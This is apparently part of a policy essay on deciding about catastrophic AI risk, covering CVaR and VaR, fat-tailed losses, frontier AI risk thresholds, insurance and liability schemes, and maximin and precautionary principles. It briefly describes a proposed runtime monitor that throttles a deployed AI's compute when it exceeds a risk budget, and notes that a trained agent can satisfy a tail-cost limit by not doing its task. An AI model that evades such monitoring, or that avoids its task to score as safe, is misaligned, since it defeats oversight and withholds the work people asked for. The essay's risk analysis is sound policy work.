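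If losses follow a bell curve, the choice between CVaR, VaR and variance hardly matters. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that, in this case, the same portfolio minimises all three when investors must give up some safety to reach a target return. At the 99% level, the CVaR of a bell curve centred on zero is only 15% above its VaR.

### Diversification and coherence

VaR can also rate spreading a risk as more dangerous than concentrating it. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing $100. The 95% VaR of either loan is zero. A lender who holds both has a 7.8% chance of at least one default, so the VaR of the pair is $100. By this measure, putting all the money into one loan is safer than splitting it between the two. CVaR is $80 for each loan and $103 for the pair, well below the sum of $160, so it correctly rates splitting the money as safer. *The Axiomatic Approach to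 Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) shows that the problem arises whenever two bad events are each too unlikely to affect VaR but the chance that at least one happens is high enough to affect it.

Faults like these led Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, to propose four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. They called a measure with all four "coherent". In terms of losses, the properties are:

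- Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of $1 raises the risk by $1.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four properties, while VaR lacks subadditivity. Föllmer and Weber still described VaR as the industry standard in 2015. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses, though national regulators have been slow to apply the change. VaR does have the advantage of being steadier. Because it is a percentile, making the largest losses in a record ten times larger doesn't change it, but can multiply CVaR.

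Föllmer and Weber note that positive homogeneity is questionable even in finance, and it is more questionable for catastrophes. A disaster that kills everyone is arguably more than ten times as bad as one that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors of the smaller disaster can rebuild. An analyst who agrees can still use CVaR, but has to measure L in lost well-being instead of deaths or dollars.

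### From expected value to maximin

Föllmer and Weber also describe CVaR as the highest expected loss that a pessimist can reach by changing the probabilities of outcomes. The pessimist may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/(1 − b), but must lower others so that the total stays at 1. The expected loss is highest when the pessimist starts with the worst outcomes and multiplies the probability of each by the full factor. If b is 95%, the factor is 20, which raises the total probability of the worst 5% of cases to 1 and leaves all other cases with a probability of 0. The expected loss is then the average over the worst 5%.

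When b is 0, the factor is 1, so the pessimist can change nothing and CVaR is the ordinary expected value. As b nears 1, the factor grows without limit, and all the probability ends up on the worst outcome that had any chance of happening, which is the outcome maximin compares.

| Level b | Largest factor | CVaR without the testing rule | CVaR with the rule, including its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
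| 0 | 1 | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 95% | 20 | $200 billion | $103 billion |
| 99% | 100 | $1 trillion | $503 billion |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $10 trillion | $5.003 trillion |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | $10 trillion | $10.003 trillion |

Greater caution favours the rule up to a b of about 99.95% and counts against it above that level. The tail there contains only the disaster, whether or not developers test their models, so halving the disaster's probability doesn't change the CVaR and only the rule's $3 billion cost makes a difference.

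At the usual levels, CVaR can reverse the result of an expected-value test. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the rule saves $0.5 billion on average and fails the expected-value test, but it lowers the 95% CVaR by $10 billion and passes on that measure. The break-even probability drops from 0.06% under expected value to 0.003% under 95% CVaR, and to 0.0006% at the 99% level. No data on AI can determine which level is right. Finance normally uses 90%, 95% or 99% by convention, but choosing among them for a whole society is a value judgement about how much the worst cases should count.

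CVaR also adds only limited caution, because it takes an average within the tail. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths both have an expected toll of one death and a 99% CVaR of 100 deaths. Someone who thinks the larger disaster deserves extra weight has to build that weight into L.

### Fat tails and scarce data

For losses that follow a power law with index a, the losses above any given level follow the same law, with that level as the new minimum. The earlier formula for the mean therefore applies directly:

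CVaR = VaR × a / (a − 1), for a > 1

At every b, CVaR is twice VaR when a is 2, three times VaR when a is 1.5 and 11 times VaR when a is 1.1. When a is 1 or less, CVaR and expected value are both infinite, and moving to a more extreme level doesn't make CVaR finite.

The forecasters' answers about AI disasters implied a value of around 0.2 for a, well within the range where CVaR is infinite. A ceiling on deaths makes CVaR finite, but if the ceiling is far above VaR, raising the ceiling tenfold raises CVaR about sixfold.

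A shortage of evidence causes similar trouble even without a power law. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) considers the case where the estimated probability that losses stay below any given amount may be wrong by up to ε. If ε is at least as large as the share of worst cases that CVaR averages over, the upper bound on CVaR is the largest possible loss. If CVaR averages over the worst 5% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the largest possible loss still gets a fifth of the weight in the bound.

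They also give a formula for ε when the analyst has n independent observations. At 95% confidence, the bound on the CVaR of the worst 5% of cases falls below the maximum loss only after about 600 observations. For the worst 0.1% of cases, it takes about 1.5 million. An analyst who knows the shape of the distribution can manage with fewer. But experts' estimates of AI catastrophe differ by tens of percentage points, so an analyst who wanted a safe upper bound on CVaR would often have to plan for the worst case, much as maximin recommends.

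The pessimist's factor of 20 doesn't help with disasters that nobody has imagined, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. It is also small compared with the disagreement about how likely the imagined disasters are. Föllmer and Weber point out that a coherent measure can be the highest expected loss across a set of plausible models, instead of relying on a single distribution. This allows for Knightian uncertainty, but someone has to decide which models are plausible.

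### Reversed plans and missing gains

A regulator who uses CVaR can end up abandoning a plan as information arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests on a new model have a 10% chance of finding a worrying sign. If they find one, releasing the model carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, while holding it back costs $2 billion. If they find none, nothing goes wrong. The regulator wants to minimize the average loss in the worst 10% of cases.

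Before the tests, the worst 10% of cases are those with the worrying sign. Across those cases, releasing the model loses $1 billion on average and holding it back loses $2 billion, so the regulator plans to release it even if the sign appears. Once the sign appears, the worst 10% becomes the worst tenth of the remaining cases. Release loses $10 billion on average in those, so the regulator holds the model back, even though the plan had already allowed for the sign. A regulator who used expected value would have planned to release the model and then done so.

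*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) contains a formal example of the same gap. For every possible set of data, a decision rule picks the action with the lowest CVaR, and the CVaR of that action is always 1. But the CVaR of the whole procedure, measured before the data arrive, is 5/4.

Developers can't rely on a plan that the regulator will predictably drop. *Dynamic coherent risk measures* rules out such plans by adding an axiom that judgements of risk at different times may not contradict each other. One way to satisfy it is to start from the last decision and work backwards. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) presents recursive calculations for some practical cases and discusses a version of CVaR for several periods. In the example above, a regulator working backwards would plan from the start to hold the model back, which makes it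 consistent but more cautious than plain CVaR recommends.

A measure of losses alone also gives no credit for gains. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a paper on training software agents by trial and error, limits the average cost in the worst 10% of an agent's attempts at a task. An agent can meet such a limit by not doing the task, so the paper also checks that the agent still performs well. Banning frontier AI would likewise score very well on a measure that counted only the harm AI causes.

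Counting lost benefits as losses solves part of the problem, because the medical advances a ban prevents then count against it. But CVaR still leaves out whatever lies outside the tail. If AI would extend lives in the best 95% of futures and do nothing in the rest, giving up those extra years would leave the 95% CVaR unchanged.

### Minimising, weighting and capping

How much this matters depends on how a regulator uses the measure. Choosing the option with the lowest CVaR is the most extreme use, since gains and costs outside the tail then count for nothing. A milder approach is to weight CVaR against the mean:

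(1 − λ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, use this formula to steer an image generator away from its worst outputs. For the testing rule, with a disaster probability of 1 in 10,000 and b at 95%, the rule passes once λ is above about 0.26. Every outcome has some influence here, but the regulator now has to defend λ as well as b.

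The third possibility is for the regulator to cap CVaR and pick the option with the best average among those under the cap. With a disaster probability of 1 in 1,000, a cap of $150 billion would require testing, because CVaR is $200 billion without the rule and $103 billion with it. A cap of $100 billion would forbid both options, so the regulator would have to find a stricter one or relax the cap. Officials can announce a cap before they know what compliance will cost, which makes it harder for them to adjust the acceptable risk afterwards to suit that cost. But a cap gives nobody a reason to reduce the risk further once CVaR is under it.

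### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Most proposals for numerical limits on AI risk borrow from nuclear and aviation safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and gives a precedent from each industry. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once per billion flight hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if that risk is below 1 in a million. Many industries that use two such limits require operators to make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

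The 1% chance of extinction over twenty years in Jones's quick calculation amounts to a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year for each person, five times the upper British limit. That limit applies to individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts this with societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. If everyone faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, individual risk is the same whether people would die separately or all at once.

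Regulators handle societal risk with frequency-severity curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit line, and the activity's curve must stay below it at every N. Each point on the line is in effect a cap on VaR. For example, allowing at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of 100 or more deaths keeps the 99.99% VaR at or below 100.

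The slope of the line determines whether it also limits the tail average. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever N rises tenfold, the line is a power law with a = 1, and expected deaths are finite only because the population is. A steeper line would keep CVaR finite even if the population were unlimited.

Koessler and colleagues don't think such limits alone should determine whether a company may release a model, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low ones. They suggest using the limit to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could cause harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. This seems a reasonable compromise, though any error in the risk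 estimate carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to see.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that limits eventually take the form of probability multiplied by severity. Its sample limit is simpler and caps the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure at 10% per year. It found no developer that had explicitly set a limit of the kind it recommends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the policy never defined "severe harm". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the industry still relies mostly on capability thresholds. Many organisations also measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever models are already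 available, every new model can pass while the total risk keeps rising.

All these schemes have difficulty with extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a standard risk assessment would seem to rate the severity as infinite, and it proposes ALARP to ease the problem. But ALARP compares the cost of a safeguard with its benefit, and no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit. ALARP works only after someone puts a finite value on survival, as Jones and Weitzman had to do.

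The newest proposal, from November 2026, is a system that would monitor a deployed AI continuously and keep its risk within a budget. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a given period and divides the budget among datasets, hardware and models. The system infers from the AI's behavior how much of each budget it is using, and intervenes when a part goes over, for instance by restricting the AI's computing resources. It aims to keep the expected harm from each part within budget with high probability. This does not limit the tail, because the actual harm can still be far larger than the expected harm.

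Suppose one AI system causes exactly one death every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a million deaths. Both use the same amount of a CENTRY budget. Their 99% CVaRs are 1 and 100 deaths, so a cap on CVaR could allow the first system and forbid the second.

Nobody seems to have proposed such a cap, or any other use of CVaR, for society's decisions about AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) comes closest. It describes a method for organisations deciding whether to use AI in a workflow, using the example of a business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them to customers. The analyst simulates the business with and without AI and compares VaR and expected shortfall. This can show that AI lowers the average loss but makes the worst losses larger.

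Because records of AI failures are few, Perrier starts from data on similar machinery and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, drawn from a fat-tailed distribution. Experts choose that probability and the fatness of the tail, and the business can correct both as its robots build up a record. A regulator of frontier AI using this method would have no data from similar machinery to start with, and could not wait for a record of catastrophes to correct the experts' guesses.

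## How insurers treat extreme losses, and what they are doing about AI

Insurers promise to pay for disasters out of limited funds, and regulators use VaR and CVaR to decide how much money insurers must hold. An AI catastrophe would combine most of the features insurers find hardest to handle, and some insurers now exclude AI from their policies. Whether a government should treat these exclusions as a sign of great danger depends on why insurers refuse to cover a risk.

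### When pooling works

Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000, and the losses are independent. No business can predict whether it will have a loss in a given year, but an insurer that covers all of them can predict quite well how many claims it will get. It expects 100, and the chance of more than 127 is less than 0.5%.

Correlation spoils this. If s is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, the standard deviation of the average loss across n policies is

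s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between any two policies. With 10,000 independent policies the result is 1% of s. If ρ is just 0.01 it is 10% of s, and no number of extra policies will bring it below that.

Pooling can also fail for independent losses if the tail is fat enough. With power-law losses, a single huge claim usually makes up most of an extreme total, so the chance that n losses together exceed some very large amount is about n times the chance that one loss does. At a far enough percentile, a pool therefore needs about n^(1/a − 1) times as much money per policy as an insurer with a single policy, where a is the exponent used earlier. For a pool of 100 policies:

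| Exponent a | Money needed per policy, compared with a single policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100 |

Pooling does not reduce risk when a is 1, and it increases risk when a is below 1. Insurers avoid the cases in the bottom rows mainly by capping what each policy pays.

### How a premium is built

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and a return for the investors whose capital will pay the claims in a bad year:

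premium = expected loss + (required return × capital) + expenses

In this example, the insurer holds enough capital to cover the gap between expected claims and the 99.5% VaR, and investors want 10% a year for putting that money at risk. The table compares the 10,000 independent losses with a case where all 10,000 businesses rely on the same system, which has a 1% chance of failing and costing each of them $100,000.

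| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.5% VaR of all claims | $12.7 million | $1 billion |
| Capital per policy | $270 | $99,000 |
| Yearly charge for capital | $27 | $9,900 |
| Premium before expenses | $1,027 | $10,900 |

Few businesses would pay $10,900 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100,000. A large insurer with many unrelated risks could charge less because the same capital can back all of them, but only if losses from the shared failure are small compared with the rest of its business.

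### European and Swiss capital rules

Article 101 of the EU's Solvency II directive (2009) requires an insurer to hold capital equal to the VaR of its own funds at 99.5% over one year. An insurer that holds exactly this amount has a 1-in-200 chance of losing all of it within the year. Switzerland's Insurance Supervision Ordinance, which sets out the Swiss Solvency Test, instead uses expected shortfall (CVaR), the average loss across the worst 1% of outcomes for the year.

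For a bell curve, the EU and Swiss figures are close, at 2.58 and 2.67 standard deviations. For a power law, the Swiss figure is 1.9 times the EU one when a is 1.5, and 5.9 times when a is 1.1. The EU measure can also miss a single rare event, as VaR did with the testing rule. If the shared system above has a 0.4% chance of failing instead of 1%, the 99.5% VaR falls from $1 billion to zero, while the Swiss measure is still $400 million.

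The EU's detailed rules partly make up for this by prescribing scenarios. For fire, an insurer using the standard formula must assume the total loss of its most heavily insured cluster of buildings within a 200-metre radius, however unlikely that is.

Both systems are meant to ensure that policyholders get paid. A one-year period suits that purpose because an insurer that has had a bad year can raise money, drop risky business or transfer its policies to a competitor. Society can't escape a catastrophe in these ways, and small yearly risks accumulate. An insurer that met the EU standard exactly every year would have an 18% chance of ruin within 40 years.

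Under solvency rules, insurers also count only the harm they have to pay for. If an AI disaster cost the world $10 trillion, an insurer with $1 billion of exposed policies would record a loss of $1 billion. If it had excluded AI from those policies, the disaster would be just as bad, but the insurer would record no loss and need no capital for the risk.

### Tools at the edge of insurability

For natural disasters, insurers rely on catastrophe models, which became standard after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several companies in 1992. A model simulates many thousands of possible years of storms, estimates the damage to each insured building and applies the terms of each policy. The result is a curve showing the chance that claims exceed any given amount. Such models can draw on long weather records and a good understanding of how wind damages buildings. Terrorists choose their targets and adapt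 to defences, so for terrorism insurers lean more on fixed scenarios, such as a bomb of a given size at a given address. A scenario shows how much the insurer would owe but not how likely the attack is. (The US government requires insurers to price hypothetical attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the same exercise for AI.)

Once an insurer knows roughly what it could owe, it can limit the amount by capping each policy or excluding a cause of loss, as ordinary home policies do with war and nuclear accidents. It can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A typical contract might pay the part of a loss between $50 million and $200 million. Reinsurers spread risks around the world, so the same capital covers a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake. But brokers estimated reinsurers' total capital at a little over $700 billion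 at the end of 2024, about a fourteenth of a $10 trillion loss.

A government can go further because it can tax and borrow after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand, which avoids most of the $9,900 charge in the example. Two long-running American programmes show how such backstops work and what they leave uncovered.

### Terrorism insurance

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and many insurers followed. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism coverage and commits the Treasury to share the losses.

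Under the terms in force since 2020, an insurer pays a deductible of 20% of the premiums it earned from the relevant kinds of policy in the previous year. An insurer that earned $1 billion in those premiums and owes $700 million after an attack would pay the first $200 million. The Treasury would pay 80% of the remaining $500 million, leaving the insurer with a total bill of $300 million. The programme applies only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million. Once losses in a year pass $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything more, and Congress would have to decide what happens to the victims.

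The Treasury charges nothing in advance and can recover its payments later through surcharges on policyholders. This keeps cover cheap and available, but the government has never put a price on the risk of extreme losses. A building owner who reduces the damage an attack would do saves the Treasury money but gets no discount from it.

Most AI disasters, including accidents at AI companies, would fall outside the programme, because an event qualifies only if someone carried it out to coerce civilians or influence a government. FDD (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, makes a similar point about cyberattacks. It says the terrorism programme was designed to restore cover that insurers had excluded, and recommends a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses that insurers already cover. Congress could create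 the new programme when it renews the terrorism programme, which expires in 2027 (FDD, 2025).

### Nuclear liability

In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a nuclear accident, and companies wouldn't build power stations if a larger one could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of that year capped their liability, and Congress has since extended the law to 2065. It now provides money in two layers:

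- The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If damage exceeds that, the owner of every large US reactor contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.

With around 95 reactors, the second layer comes to nearly $16 billion and the total to a little over $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do about losses above it.

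The second layer needs no capital in advance and makes each owner liable for the others' mistakes. Partly because of this shared liability, the industry set up an institute to inspect and rate its plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The layer works because there are many reactors, and an accident at one leaves the owners of the rest able to pay. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and a disaster caused by one could ruin the others too.

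A cap on liability also leaves large losses with the public, but removing the cap doesn't by itself make a company able to pay. Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability for the 2011 Fukushima accident, though it required only ¥120 billion of cover per site. Japan's government has put the cost of the accident at over ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion), and the state had to step in to keep the operator solvent and paying compensation.

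### The AI market in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by rewording policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms, wrote optional exclusions for generative AI that US insurers could use from January 2026. AI Central's *The coverage gap* points out that an exclusion takes effect when a policy renews, without a law or court ruling. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* warned that companies might then have to carry a risk they can't easily quantify.

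Most policies still don't mention AI, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A policy written to cover a data breach or a manager's negligence may also cover the same loss when an AI agent causes it, though the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent coverage. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They sorted the threats into those that insurers expressly cover, those that existing policies may cover silently, those that insurers exclude, and those that conventional private insurance can't handle.

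AI claims so far give insurers little guidance on extreme losses. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, told investors in October 2026 that there had been very limited claim activity and that the industry needed to understand how AI risks aggregate (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle opposed broad exclusions, though brokers earn their living by arranging cover. A month later the insurer Allianz Commercial warned that confirmed AI claims understate the exposure, because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' liability and other policies (Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). If that is right, insurers can't reliably record small AI losses, let alone estimate large ones.

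How the risks aggregate matters more than the number of claims. Rosanes (2026) reported in November, in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, that research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that AI losses can be correlated even when customers use different AI providers. This may be because competing models learn from much of the same data, run on the same cloud services and are vulnerable to the same attacks. An insurer that spreads its business across providers may therefore still have a ρ well above zero, and the earlier formula shows that even a small correlation can undo the benefit of pooling.

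AI companies also acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its stock market listing, warns in its risk factors that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the passage quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise.

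This warning is weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and the warning describes what could happen without estimating its chance. It is better evidence about insurance capacity, since Anthropic had good reason to reassure investors that it was well insured. The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), and a catastrophe would cost far more.

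In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published four proposals for restoring the market. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, called for:

- a national database of AI incidents, run by the federal standards agency NIST
- a working group of state insurance regulators on AI exclusions
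- a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson, introduced in stages
- licensed independent bodies to verify AI systems

The database and the verifiers would help insurers price ordinary failures, which happen often enough to leave a record. They would help less with unprecedented disasters, so the backstop would have to cover most of the extreme losses. Allen mainly wants to speed up AI adoption, and a backstop would probably do that. But unless companies paid for it according to their risk, it would also subsidise the most dangerous uses.

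### Regulation by insurance

Supporters of insurance hope that it can make AI safer as well as compensate victims. LawAI points to car insurers, which encourage safety training and monitor how customers drive. An insurer that reduces accidents can charge less and win customers, and every accident it prevents after selling a policy saves it money. An AI insurer might demand outside testing before covering a model and charge more if the model did badly.

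Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm on balance only when the insurer's monitoring and pricing outweigh moral hazard. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to gain market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout thinks the net effect of insurance is most favourable for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since a company's customers have less reason to punish it for those.

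Part of the reason is that many companies are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages a court might award. Suppose an AI developer has $200 billion to lose and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. A safety measure that halves the chance is worth $5 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer. If the law made the developer insure itself for another $300 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the measure would also cut the expected claims behind the premium by $150 million. The total of $250 million would still be only a twentieth of the benefit to society. Closing the gap would take far more cover than the world's reinsurers could provide.

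Trout doesn't expect the market to do this by itself, and proposes a narrow legal mandate. A few leading developers would have to insure against the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover, because these leave the risk with that company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which didn't fund the research. The proposal resembles the shared layer in nuclear liability, and has the same weakness in an industry with so few companies.

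Insurers can also price only the liability that the law creates. If Congress capped damages from AI at $16 billion, as it has for reactors, neither developers nor insurers would have a financial reason to prevent harm above that level. Current policy may move in this direction. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a White House task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose AI problems. Better disclosure would give insurers data they badly need, but companies with less liability have less reason to buy insurance or meet an insurer's conditions.

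Finally, courts cannot compensate anyone for some harms, such as human extinction, so an insurer that covered only extinction would never have to pay a claim. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer also risked a disaster too large to compensate. Suppose a developer creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion, and a 1-in-20 chance of a small accident from the same cause. To make the developer face the full expected loss, a court would have to add $200 billion to the damages for the small accident. The court would need to estimate both probabilities to calculate that figure, and few developers could pay it.

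### Reading an insurer's refusal

When insurers refuse to cover AI, it is evidence that they can't price or can't bear the tail of the risk, or sometimes only that the policy wording is unclear. It doesn't measure society's expected loss. In the earlier table, the expected loss was $1,000 per policy in both cases, but only the shared failure was too expensive to insure. Car crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans every year, yet insurers compete to cover them because the losses are frequent and mostly independent.

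Even a quoted premium can mislead a regulator about risk. Dividing the $10,900 premium by the $100,000 loss would imply a 10.9% chance of failure, nearly 11 times the true figure. A regulator could also underestimate the risk from a cheap policy with a low cap, because its price may reflect almost nothing about a disaster that would cause a thousand times more damage than the policy covers.

A regulator deciding on the testing rule should therefore keep its estimates of a 1-in-1,000 probability and a $10 trillion loss when insurers withdraw. But without insurance, more of the loss falls on the people the disaster hits. Each lost dollar hurts more as they get poorer, so the same $10 trillion loss reduces welfare more than if insurers had spread it widely. This is a reason to value prevention more highly for disasters that leave survivors to compensate, but not for extinction.

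## The case for maximin and precaution

Calculating expected welfare, CVaR or an insurance premium requires probabilities. Supporters of maximin and the precautionary principle start from cases where nobody has good estimates of them. The strongest version of their position is fairly narrow. They argue that it is reasonable to avoid a disaster if officials can't tell how likely it is, if it would be intolerable, and if avoiding it means giving up little that people care about.

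### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of this position comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a 1971 book, imagines people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. To explain maximin, Rawls uses a table of gains and losses like this one:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst case |
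|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 | −$700 |
| Decision B | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 | −$800 |
| Decision C | $500 | $600 | $800 | $500 |

Maximin picks C because its worst outcome is the best of the three worst outcomes. It would still pick C if the third circumstance had an 80% chance and the others 10% each, even though the expected value would then be $1,110 for B and only $750 for C.

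Ignoring probabilities therefore needs a justification. Rawls, borrowing from the economist William Fellner, describes three conditions that together provide one:

- The probabilities are unknown, or so insecure that the chooser should sharply discount them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

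Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to a high degree, and wrote that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide" for choosing under uncertainty. He also thought people should be especially sceptical of probability estimates when a decision is fundamental and they have to justify it to others. A government that lets companies build something that might kill everyone is in roughly that position, because it would have to justify the risk to people who would never have taken it.

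Rawls later said that the first condition need hold only in part, as long as the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. That makes the argument easier to apply to AI, where estimates exist but few people trust them.

### Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot.

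Knowing the probabilities can change the answer. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, supposes that option A has a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100 and a 1-in-10-million chance of being shot. Even if the shot is always fatal, that risk costs $1 at a $10 million value of a statistical life, so A looks much better than B.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could block a proposal by inventing a disaster worse than those already suggested. Gardiner thinks both climate change and genetically modified crops are reasonable cases for the principle. For climate change, Gardiner's reasons are that the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disputes the last point, arguing that cutting emissions fast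 enough to stabilise them would raise energy prices and probably cause a good deal of poverty and unemployment.

Another objection to *A core precautionary principle* is that no single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that together they fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. That may well be true of navigation, but such practices develop through long experience of accidents, which regulators of frontier AI don't have.

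### Weak, strong and catastrophic-harm versions

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only that reason for inaction. An analyst who relies on expected value could accept the principle without changing their method, since calculating expected value never required certainty.

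Under the strong version, uncertainty is a reason to act. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, states it this way: if we can't rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. Some strong versions also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. The weak version would let Congress adopt the testing rule without proof that frontier models are dangerous, whereas reversing the burden of proof would bar anyone from releasing a model until its developer had shown it was safe.

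Critics often call the precautionary principle too vague to use. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, reply that it is no vaguer in principle than other decision rules, and that elaboration and practice can make it precise. That is a fair answer, but most of the elaboration remains to be done for AI, where nobody has settled what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe.

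A catastrophic-harm version of the precautionary principle keeps the strong version's demand but applies it only to the worst outcomes. Sunstein, who has worked on this idea for two decades, rejected the strong principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions create risks of their own. He then proposed two narrower principles in a 2006 article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic". Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unclear, governments should be willing to pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when a harm would be catastrophic.

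Sunstein gave three reasons for the catastrophic-harm principle. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses. Politicians put off precautions that impose costs now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The first two are reasons to apply expected value properly, so only the third is a reason to depart from it.

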